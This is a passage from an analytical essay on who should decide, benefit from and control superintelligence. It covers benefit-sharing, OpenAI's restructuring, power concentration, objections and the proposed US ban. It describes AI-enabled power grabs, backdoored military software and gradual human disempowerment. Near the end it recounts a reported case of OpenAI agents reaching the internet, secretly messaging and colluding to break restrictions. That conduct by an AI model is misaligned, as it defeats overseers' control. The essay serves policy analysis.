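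The two groups could accept very different levels of risk. Suppose a successful launch lets everyone live to 150. If only expected years of life mattered, a 50-year-old with one year left would accept a launch with up to a 99% chance of killing everyone (1 − 1/100). A healthy 20-year-old with 60 years left would accept up to 54% (1 − 60/130).

But a dying patient who takes an unproven drug risks only their own life, while a launch would risk the 20-year-old's life too. A sick person has a strong claim to other people's help, but not to help that might kill those people without their agreement. Giving extra votes to the people with the most at stake wouldn't settle the matter either, because children also have an enormous amount at stake.

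It also isn't clear that people near the end of life want superintelligence built quickly. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, opponents of superhuman AI tended to be older and supporters young men. But in polls about the pace of AI in general, people under 30 are more worried than people over 60. Age is only a rough guide to illness, but these results don't support claims to speak for the dying.

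The objection still shows that a majority that votes to wait has obligations to the people who will die during the wait. The majority could meet some of these obligations by paying for the fastest possible progress with medical tools that don't need superintelligence, and by reviewing the decision regularly.

### Whose interests policy already counts

Critics of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that its focus on people alive today was too narrow to guide policy. Bostrom answered that real policy is usually based on even narrower concerns. Voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and care relatively little about living people in other countries. They also spend much less on preventing climate change than on services for people alive now, and often leave later generations with large debts.

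Much of this describes politics accurately, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. One critic suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Almost all of them would surely call it a catastrophe, even though it would not damage anyone's health or shorten anyone's life.

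Bostrom's remark also describes how governments behave without justifying it. If American voters care little about people in Nigeria or Indonesia, they are poorly placed to accept a risk on those people's behalf. The more narrowly a country's policy serves its own citizens, the less its consent can stand in for everyone else's.

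## Who would share the gains and hold the power

The conditional case requires developers to share the gains as well as give people a say. Whether they share the gains will depend on who holds power afterwards. Whoever controls a superintelligence might not need other people's work, taxes or votes, which would leave those people with little leverage to demand a share.

### Twelve aims for policy

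In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) set out 12 desiderata, or desirable features, for governing the arrival of superintelligence. They ask how superintelligence should change the priorities of people with very different political views, without defending one theory of justice. For example, a socialist and a libertarian disagree about how much the state should spend on the poor, but both have more reason to support a minimum income if it costs almost nothing.

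Nine of the desiderata concern efficiency, population and process:

| Heading | Desideratum | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence very probably arrives, and useful products reach people soon |
| Efficiency | AI safety | Developers can make systems behave as intended without great cost or delay, and have reason to be cautious |
| Efficiency | Conditional stabilization | If only drastic measures such as global surveillance can prevent a catastrophe, someone takes them in time |
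| Efficiency | Non-turbulence | Political systems adapt without chaos or conflict |
| Population | Mind crime prevention | Nobody mistreats sentient digital minds, or as few people as possible do |
| Population | Population policy | Societies coordinate the creation of new beings, so that numbers don't outrun resources or swamp elections |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding | Whoever governs the transition understands the technology and can rethink old assumptions |
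| Process | Speed and decisiveness | Governments can act fast worldwide, or can slow development until they are ready |
| Process | Adaptability | Laws and norms can change to fit new circumstances |

The other three concern allocation, or who gets what:

- Universal benefit means that everyone alive at the transition, and anyone else it could harm, gets part of the benefit as compensation for the risk.
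- Epsilon-magnanimity means that once a tiny fraction of the world's resources would be enough to satisfy a value that few people object to except on grounds of cost, someone spends it. (Epsilon is the mathematician's symbol for a very small amount.) This could cover a basic income and welfare for every human, and also community projects, art and kindness to animals.
- Continuity means that institutions stay stable enough for people to make agreements and rely on them, including social safety nets. It also means that wealth and power don't become more concentrated, or change hands more, than they have to.

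To explain universal benefit, Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If a superintelligence kills everyone, she dies too, so it is fair that she gains something if it goes well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which people should receive compensation for bearing a risk, whether or not the harm happens. Compensation for the risk of extinction could not wait until after the harm, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

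The American figures that Jones uses value a year of life at about $250,000, so 40 years are worth $10 million and a 1% risk of losing them is worth $100,000. Compensating 8 billion people in full at that rate would cost $800 trillion, more than six times what the world produces in a year. Using lower values for poorer people would reduce the total, but the girl in Azerbaijan would then get less than an American for the same risk. Developers could therefore pay only out of the gains, after a successful launch, when nobody may be able to force them to.

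The principle is also vague about how much each person should receive. Bostrom and colleagues say that the girl's benefit should be commensurate with her risk, but their formal wording requires only "some share", so giving each person a dollar would satisfy it.

Continuity is more open to dispute, because it protects people who already have wealth and power. If everyone drew a new place in society at random, the poor would gain on average and the rich would lose. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people who want to help the poor usually want less inequality, not just for a few poor people to swap places with the rich. That is right, but someone with nothing to lose still has less reason than a landowner to care about continuity.

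### Why sharing could be cheap

Bostrom and colleagues think the cost of sharing could become trivial. They imagine giving everyone $40,000 a year out of 5% of world output. For the 7.6 billion people alive when they wrote, this would take an economy of

7.6 billion × $40,000 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $6 quadrillion,

which is 50 to 75 times the output of 2017, depending on how one adjusts for prices. With 8 billion people and output of about $120 trillion, roughly today's level, a fixed share would give each person these amounts a year:

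| World output | 0.1% share | 1% share | 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | $15 | $150 | $750 |
| 10 times today's | $150 | $1,500 | $7,500 |
| 50 times today's | $750 | $7,500 | $37,500 |
| 1,000 times today's | $15,000 | $150,000 | $750,000 |

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that keeping generosity above zero should take priority over raising its average level. In a poor world, it hardly matters whether a country gives away 0.1% of its income or nothing, but in a world 1,000 times richer, 0.1% would be enough to end poverty everywhere. In their example, a planner who cares only slightly about animals will act against factory farming once society is rich enough, but one who doesn't care at all never will.

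But sharing would become cheap only gradually. World output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century. At that pace, a fiftyfold increase would take about 200 years, and even if the economy grew by 10% a year, it would take 41 years. Many people could lose their jobs long before a 5% share was enough to live on, so sharing would require much more generosity in the early years than later.

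The best time to agree on sharing the gains is before anyone knows who will build superintelligence first, because the winner will have no selfish reason to sign. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, because the first trillion dollars do a country much more good than the hundredth trillion.

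This argument works better for wealth than for power. Bostrom and colleagues say that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. That is surely true of most people, but the leaders of states and AI companies are unusually ambitious, and some of them might take the gamble.

### What has become of the promises

AI developers and researchers have promised for years to share the gains. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which more than 5,700 people have signed, state that superintelligence should serve "all humanity rather than one state or organization". They also state that prosperity should be broadly shared, but include no way to enforce this.

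In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use its influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also pledged that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the general aim. Altman warns that a few companies could hold power by controlling superintelligence, says he would much rather spread that power among people, and wants democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI. But his new principles leave out the pledge to stop competing, and offer only to collaborate with other AGI projects at times. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that OpenAI now emphasizes AGI less than it used to. Gioino (2026) reports that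 OpenAI removed all mention of safety from its mission statement when it restructured, though the statement still says AGI should benefit all of humanity.

The restructuring also changed who gets the money. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The 2025 deal abolished this capped-profit model, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control and holds 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft got 27% and access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032.

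As a simplified example of what the change could mean, suppose investors had put in $20 billion and could take out at most 100 times that, or $2 trillion, before the nonprofit received anything.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $98 trillion | $26 trillion |

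The new structure is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, but much worse if it builds something that transforms the economy, which is the case the cap was designed for.

OpenAI's chair, Taylor, defends the deal in *Built to benefit everyone*, arguing that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation will have to spend on philanthropy. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, compares the deal to a mugger who settles for half your money, because the nonprofit used to hold most of the rights to future profits. He thinks a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI answers that the Foundation can receive extra shares if the company reaches a certain valuation. That would narrow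 the gap, but in the largest scenario the Foundation would need nearly all of the company to match what it would have had under the cap.

### Contracts, public funds and access

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies replace vague promises with a binding contract. A company that signed would have to give away a substantial part of its profits if they exceeded roughly 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion a year today. If a company's profits equaled 5% of world output and it gave away half of the amount above the threshold, each person on Earth could receive $300 a year at today's output, or $15,000 if output were 50 times larger.

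American company directors have to act in the company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors could still sign a windfall clause, a commitment to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, because it would probably never cost the company anything and would earn goodwill from employees, customers and governments. By the same logic, signing becomes harder to justify as enormous profits become more likely. The clause also leaves open who would distribute the money and how.

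Governments could instead tax AI companies or own part of them. OpenAI (2026) says it will work with policymakers on an economic agenda that includes tax changes, new safety nets and public wealth funds, which hold investments on citizens' behalf. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian, and Alaska's fund paid each eligible resident a dividend of $1,000 in 2025. These funds show that public ownership can work, but neither pays dividends to foreigners. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that taxes have the same limit, because they mostly benefit people in the country that collects them.

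Poorer countries could lose from AI unless richer ones share the gains. Many countries escaped poverty by using cheap labour to make goods for export. If machines do that work more cheaply, poorer countries lose this route out of poverty, and people in rich countries who lose their jobs may buy fewer imports. Cash from richer countries would help, but a country that depends on it can lose it after the donor's next election.

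Access to the technology would give poorer countries more independence. They could get rights to make the drugs it discovers, a guaranteed amount of computing power, or data centres on their own territory. But the first states to build superintelligence might forbid everyone else to build it, much as the first nuclear powers tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries would then get only the inventions the leaders chose to share. They might benefit from a free chatbot, for example, without having any say over the system behind it.

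### Ruling without anyone's cooperation

Contracts, taxes and shares are worth something only if courts and governments can enforce them. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how control of advanced AI could remove that enforcement. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If AI systems loyal to the dictator did those jobs, the dictator would no longer depend on people who could refuse. Drones and robots would put down a protest that human soldiers might have joined.

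An elected leader could use such an army to stay in office illegally. A company that built it could hide instructions in the software, and a foreign state could hack in and take control of the weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a leading company could also build its own army if AI made industry grow fast enough. That seems much less likely than a seizure of power by people who already run a state, because the company would have to build its weapons before the government noticed and stopped it.

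Power could also become concentrated without violence. Workers can bargain because employers need them, but if AI does nearly all the work, income goes mainly to the owners of capital and land. The leading country or company could also buy up scarce minerals, file huge numbers of patents, or claim resources in space before anyone else can reach them.

A small lead can grow if growth itself keeps speeding up. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with two economies that both grow according to e^(*t*²), with one of them a single period ahead. The ratio between them is

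e^((*t*+1)² − *t*²) = e^(2*t*+1).

The ratio is about 20 after one period and 150 after two, although both follow the same path. Under ordinary steady growth, it would stay constant. The formula is only an illustration, and shortages of energy or materials would eventually slow the leader, but by then the leader might already be too strong for the others to resist.

These dangers could arrive before superintelligence. People who already have power and willing AI helpers should be able to take over more easily than an AI acting alone, so a less capable system might be enough, even a perfectly obedient one.

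MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies, and training AI systems to refuse to help with extreme grabs for power, even legal ones. They also want AI researchers to band together while companies still need them and refuse to work for any company or government that crosses agreed lines.

But one of the 12 desiderata, conditional stabilization, might require concentrating power in a single actor strong enough to suppress a technology that could destroy the world. An actor that strong could also suppress its opponents. Limiting its power to a few specific dangers would help, as long as somebody else could enforce the limit.

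Voting might not protect people either if digital minds gain the vote. A wealthy group could copy a supporter a billion times and win every election. Bostrom and colleagues see three options: deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let people in effect buy votes. Restricting the creation of voters seems the least bad. It would also protect any equal payment to each person, which would shrink to almost nothing if the number of recipients could keep doubling overnight.

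### Whose values, and for how long

AI developers already write documents, called model specifications, about how their systems should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a hard case in which an AI told to obey both the US Constitution and the president receives a presidential order that may be unconstitutional. If the AI refuses only when it is certain, a clever president could seize power through a series of doubtful orders, but if it refuses whenever it has any doubt, a company's software is overruling an elected leader on questions the courts haven't settled. Whoever writes the rule for such cases has real political power, and today the people who write it are mostly employees of AI companies.

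It might also be impossible to change the values later. A ruler's human supporters grow old, change their minds and have children who disagree with them. A regime that relied on AI could save a copy of a perfectly loyal system and restore it whenever a newer version became less loyal. Constitutions and scriptures last for centuries because people can copy the words exactly, but each generation interprets them differently. A regime could keep the interpretation the same too, by copying the AI that interprets the text.

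MacAskill and Moorhouse describe other routes to this kind of value lock-in. Surveillance could identify dissenters early, and future technology might let parents fix their children's beliefs. Two countries could have machines enforce a treaty forever, even if both came to regret it. A world government would have no rivals to replace it if it went wrong.

Locking in the values of 1900 would have been a disaster, since New Zealand was then the only country where women could vote in national elections. People in 2126 may think some of today's values are just as bad. But an AI system whose values anyone can easily change is also dangerous, because a would-be dictator who gained access could change them. The obvious compromise is to let the values change only slowly and with wide agreement, as many constitutions do.

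Even wide agreement might not mean much if AI could talk people into anything. Bostrom and colleagues call such a system a "super-persuader" and suggest that a person's consent might then count only if they had a capable AI adviser of their own. The adviser would help only if someone other than the persuader's owner controlled it.

### Whether wide access is too dangerous

Spreading the technology widely would prevent a monopoly, but it would also give more people the means to cause a catastrophe. Altman accepts this and expects that OpenAI may sometimes have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". A company that profits from controlling access shouldn't be the only judge of when such a trade-off is necessary.

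The conflict depends on what people share. Paying everyone a dividend doesn't help anyone make a virus. Letting everyone use a system that refuses dangerous requests adds some risk, and releasing copies that people can run and alter themselves adds much more. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour giving as many people as possible access to superintelligent advice while withholding specific knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons. This would spread most of the benefits, but whoever runs the system could still cut people off.

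Shared control could reduce both dangers. Suppose ten organisations each have a 1% chance of wanting to do something catastrophic. If each has its own superintelligence, the chance that at least one of them tries is 1 − 0.99^10, or almost 10%. If they share one system and at least six must approve any dangerous action, the chance falls to about 1 in 5 billion. The real chance would be much higher, because members of a group often share motives and mistakes, but the arrangement would still be far safer than ten separate systems. Shared control would also be slower, which could be a problem if a crisis required a decision within hours.

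### Whether the worst off can afford to wait

All these arrangements take time to negotiate, and the people who most need help are least able to wait. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that it favours launching sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose, more to gain and less chance of surviving a delay. Life expectancy at birth is over 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap in the years people have left is smaller, because poor countries have younger populations.

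His basic timing model shows how much people's interests differ. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Someone with ten years left to live does best if the launch comes after about four months, when the risk is 48%. Someone with 60 years left does best to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%. Prioritarians who consider the first person worse off would favor a date closer to that person's.

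But it isn't obvious that the old are worse off than the young. Bostrom considers four ways to judge this:

| What makes someone worse off | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|
| Having fewer years left | Earlier |
| Having lived fewer years so far | Later |
| Having a shorter life in total | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Dying before about 70, with little value in living longer | Much later |

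He rejects the second with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a treatment, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim. The third way treats them equally. It favours the old in rich countries because today's young people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress.

Bostrom responds to the fourth by arguing that old age seems less valuable mainly because it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but someone can accept it and still think that a child has a stronger claim to reach 70 than an 80-year-old has to reach 150, especially when the launch that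 might save the older person could kill the child.

Bostrom says that who gets the gains is outside the scope of his paper, but for the poor the argument depends on it. Take someone with 30 years left who would have 120 with the new treatments. If *a* is the chance of getting them after a successful launch, an immediate launch is better than none only if the extinction risk is below

1 − 30/(30 + 90*a*).

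The figure is 75% if the person is certain to be treated, 23% if the chance of treatment is one in ten, and zero if there is no chance. A launch that cures only the rich exposes the poor to the danger without benefiting them, so prioritarians have no reason to hurry it.

Waiting for fair terms can therefore be worth it even for people who might die during the wait. If an old person has a 10% chance of dying each year, and a sharing agreement would raise their chance of treatment from 50% to 90%, they should accept a delay of up to about five and a half years. If their chance without the agreement were only 10%, they should accept up to almost 21 years. These figures count only the chance of living to receive the treatment. They also assume that the delay produces the agreement, and a dying person would be right to demand evidence of that.

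Governments can avoid most of this delay by negotiating while safety research is still under way. If a safe system is ready before they finish, they could at least settle access to medicine first, so that a patient with a year to live doesn't have to wait for an agreement on how to divide other wealth.

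## Arguments that no condition would answer

Some people would oppose superintelligence even if it were safe, fairly shared and approved by voters, and others would build it even if it met none of those conditions. Both groups reject the conditional case because they think its conditions are about the wrong things.

An objection that no condition could answer has to apply to every superintelligence, however carefully people build it. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection doesn't, because they blame only current techniques. Other arguments oppose ever building one. The first is that people would permanently lose control even to a kind machine, so a vote beforehand would not help much. The second is that a world with nothing left to do would be a bad place to live, so the promised benefits would partly be harms. The third is that intelligence itself is dangerous, so no developer could manage the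 risk.

### Losing control to a kind machine

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why someone might refuse a superintelligence even if it ran the world well, cured diseases, kept the peace and never hurt anyone. Pettit holds that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Bernie Sanders expresses a similar moral belief in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), writing that "human beings must retain control of this planet".

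The argument also rests on the factual assumption that people couldn't take control back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control permanently without any machine seizing power. They might hand over decisions because AI makes better ones, until human choices hardly affect the economy, culture or government. If people handed over 5% of their remaining decisions each year, they would make about 21% of the decisions they make now after 30 years, and about 5% after 60. Each step could be sensible and popular even though nobody had agreed to the result.

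OpenAI accepts much of this. In its *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman grant that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, and would rather never build one than surrender control. But they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and propose limits, which could rise over time, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This turns the objection into another condition, that AI should never get so far ahead that people can't overrule it.

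A system probably could not meet this condition and still be superintelligent in the full sense. People could keep a veto over a machine whose reasons they can't follow, but it would be of little use because they wouldn't know when to use it, just as a passenger who can't fly wouldn't know when to grab an aircraft's controls. Strict limits would avoid this problem by keeping AI below the level at which it starts, but then OpenAI would be promising something less than superintelligence.

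A better reply is that most people control very little now. Someone living under a dictator might have more choice in daily life under a benevolent AI. Pettit's defenders can answer that dictators die and crowds sometimes overthrow them, so the objection is strongest if the machine's power would be permanent. If a country let AI run its public services for 20 years and then took them back without much trouble, people who fear permanent dependence would have a reason to worry less, but this wouldn't persuade someone who thinks humans should never be second to anything.

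### When nobody needs your help

Another objection is that people need to be useful. A superintelligence would be a better doctor, engineer and teacher than any human, so nobody would need a person to do these jobs. Bostrom takes this problem seriously in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem. He distinguishes shallow redundancy from deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, people no longer have to work for money but can still fill their lives with sport, study and raising children. In deep redundancy, they have no practical reason to do those things either, because a pill keeps everyone fit, a machine puts knowledge straight into the brain, and robots look after children better than parents do.

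Bostrom replies that a good life doesn't depend only on being useful. People could still have great pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole but chooses to follow rules that make it difficult, and the effort is real even though the goal is invented. Traditions and relationships can also give people things to do that a machine can't do for them. For example, a friend who wants you to speak at her wedding wouldn't be satisfied with a better speech from a robot.

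Board games give some evidence for both sides. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still love playing chess. But the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later and called AI an entity that "cannot be defeated". A player who wants to be the best in the world loses almost everything when a machine plays better, but this matters little to someone who plays for fun.

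Losing a job usually reduces people's happiness by more than the lost income can explain, which seems to support the objection. But the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became more satisfied with life when they retired, even though they were already out of work. Much of the harm apparently came from failing to do what others expected of them. If nobody had to work, that part of the harm would disappear. Retired people, though, can look back on decades when others needed them, which a child born into Bostrom's solved world could never do.

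Some purposes have no good substitute. A cancer researcher wants to cure cancer, and wouldn't be satisfied with a game about curing it. If a superintelligence found the cure first, the researcher would lose that purpose, but patients would be cured, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify leaving them ill to prevent that loss. This argument for never building superintelligence therefore requires the strong moral belief that being needed matters more than what the machine would provide, and the factual belief that most people couldn't build a satisfying life from activities they chose. The best evidence on the factual belief would come from communities where people have had a secure income and little necessary work for a generation or more, especially from those who grew up there.

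### Whether intelligence is itself the danger

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence may itself be hazardous. If that is right, building something much more intelligent is a mistake whatever its goals are.

The history of life gives the idea some support. In a 1995 exchange with the astronomer Carl Sagan, the biologist Ernst Mayr pointed out that only one of the perhaps 50 billion species that have lived on Earth developed the intelligence needed for a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, evolved independently dozens of times. If high intelligence reliably helped species survive, one might expect it to have evolved more often. A 2016 study of mammals by Alejandro González-Voyer and colleagues found that species with larger brains are more vulnerable to extinction because they tend to have longer pregnancies and fewer young.

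Neither finding transfers easily to AI. Intelligence might be rare because brains use a lot of energy or because the right steps seldom happen in the right order, but neither explanation would mean that intelligence is dangerous. The mammal result depends on slow reproduction, whereas software can copy itself in minutes. Larger brains seem to help birds survive, since Daniel Sol and colleagues found in 2005 that larger-brained species were more likely to survive when people introduced them to new places.

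A stronger version of the argument is based on the dangers that people have created. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guesses that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century is about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together and 1 in 6 from all causes. Excluding the 1 in 10 that he assigns to AI still leaves roughly 1 in 15, more than 600 times the natural risk. On Ord's numbers, intelligence has added far more risk than it could remove even by preventing every natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact.

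But this doesn't show that more intelligence would add more risk. Nuclear weapons are dangerous because people can build them and can't reliably agree not to use them. If the danger comes from people having more power than ability to cooperate, a machine that is better at both might reduce it. Ord himself thinks the present danger could be temporary. The evidence is also limited to one technological species, which hasn't gone extinct.

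The evolutionary argument combines a factual belief that intelligence, at every level, creates dangers faster than it creates defences with a moral belief that humanity's survival matters more than anything a smarter machine could add. Several decades in which AI improved while the risks of war and engineered pandemics clearly fell would be good evidence against the factual belief. Discovering an alien civilisation that had lasted for millions of years would be even better evidence, though we can't count on finding one.

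### The case for refraining

In *Planet in Peril* (2022), the historian Michael Bess treats AI as one of humanity's four greatest challenges, along with climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. He argues against building superintelligence. That policy is attractive if people already have a decent future without superintelligence, a mistake with it could be final, and societies can leave a powerful technology alone. The first condition is partly a moral judgement about how much progress is enough. It is also easier to accept if tool AI can deliver most of the cures.

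There is some historical evidence that societies can refuse a technology. Most countries have signed the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, many forbid the cloning of human babies, and a 1995 agreement banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. None of these bans has an expiry date or a test for lifting it. But the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty. Nobody expected blinding lasers or cloned babies to cure cancer or earn a trillion dollars, either, as some people expect of superintelligent AI.

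Even so, it isn't obvious why a cautious person should prefer "never" to "not yet". As long as the conditions remain in force, each generation can refuse again, and it may know more than the last. The best argument for "never" is that the people applying the test will make mistakes. As with yearly referendums, the risk accumulates. A panel with a 2% chance each year of wrongly approving a dangerous system has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 50 years. A permanent ban has no panel to fool or lobby, but a later government can repeal it, possibly for worse reasons than a panel of scientists would have had.

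Someone who opposes building superintelligence mainly because they distrust institutions should be open to evidence about those institutions. If regulators had spent decades resisting pressure and rejecting dangerous but profitable systems, a conditional ban would look much safer.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most serious attempt to put permanent refusal into law. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

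Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers any AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Their earlier summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence more broadly. It included systems that merely match people across a wide range of tasks, so it would have banned AGI.

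The later definition is still much wider than the usual one, which requires a system to greatly outperform all humans at essentially everything. A system that beat people in 60 fields out of 100 and was hopeless in the other 40 would meet the later definition. The part about destroying humanity doesn't require general ability, so it could apply to a narrow system that was very good at designing viruses. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent disasters, but the ban would also cover some tool AI.

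The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The ban on deception will be hard to apply, since a model that can write a good detective story can probably also mislead a reader.

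The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. By common estimates, training GPT-4 in 2022 took about twice that many, so the pause would cover essentially every leading model. According to The Standard, until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or release any that weren't already out. Unless the law made exceptions, this could stop a company from retraining a model to fix a safety problem. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment.

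Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare these prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property, which Sanders and Casar call a "corporate death penalty". Other offenders could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry.

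The ban and the pause differ from the *Statement on Superintelligence* mainly in how they would end:

| Measure | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in |
| The Act's ban | Development, deployment, acquisition and distribution of superintelligence | A new law |
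| The Act's pause | Training, modification and release of other advanced AI | A fully staffed department with safety rules in place |

The pause ends when a government office is ready, which doesn't show that any AI system is safe. The *Statement* sets a much harder test. The permanent ban has no test, but Congress can repeal any law, so in practice supporters of superintelligence would have to win a political fight instead of convincing scientists. A conditional ban also gives companies a reason to pay for safety research, because success would let them build superintelligence, while a permanent ban would give them more reason to pay for lobbying.

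The sponsors' reasons support a conditional ban better than a permanent one. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) recounts that in July more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. This is alarming evidence of how well companies control AI in 2026, but weak evidence of how well they will control it in 2076. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sanders conceded in his December speech that the experts' fears may turn out to be misplaced, and said he "would rather be safe than sorry". That is a good reason to wait, but it gets weaker as the evidence of safety improves. Only his belief that humans must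 stay in control could justify keeping the ban regardless of what scientists discover.

Some supporters also seem to want less than a permanent ban. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who endorsed a ban "for the foreseeable future". The Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety campaign group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

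Neither bill has passed. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Senate bill hasn't moved since it went to the Commerce Committee in September. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each Congress, so Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026) finds that the idea is gaining support among rising progressives. But President Trump could veto the bill, and an override would take two thirds of each chamber. Trump told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", although Common Dreams points out that he seemed to be using the word for AI in general.

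### AI as humanity's successor

A few people would build superintelligent AI even if it replaced humanity, because they think the result could still be good. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in 1988. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, has argued in talks since 2023 that people should prepare for succession to AI instead of resisting it. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark recalls a party at which Google's co-founder Larry Page defended digital life as the next step in evolution and called Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans.

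Some of this depends on the claim that succession is inevitable, but inevitability would not be a reason to hurry, just as the certainty of death is not a reason to die sooner. The claim that succession would be good is more interesting.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, has made the most careful argument for something like this. He doesn't need to claim that replacement would be better, only that it need not destroy the future's value. His reasoning is roughly this:

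1. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave an empty planet, but AI systems that displaced people would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own.
2. These systems could well be conscious, or at least have preferences that matter morally.
3. Because they learn from human writing, they may share many human ideas and values.
4. Humans mostly spend their resources on themselves and their families, so a future under human control wouldn't be especially good by impartial standards.

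Therefore a future that AI systems control might be worth about as much as one that humans control.

This matters for the impersonal argument for caution. Binder's launch threshold, λ/(λ + *r*), assumes that a failed launch leaves nothing of value. Suppose instead that it leaves behind an AI civilisation worth a share *f* of what humans would have achieved. The launch threshold then becomes

*p* = λ/[(λ + *r*)(1 − *f*)].

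With the yearly extinction risk from other causes (λ) at 0.1% and the AI risk falling by 10% a year, as before, the results are:

| Value of the AI future compared with the human one | Risk at which to launch |
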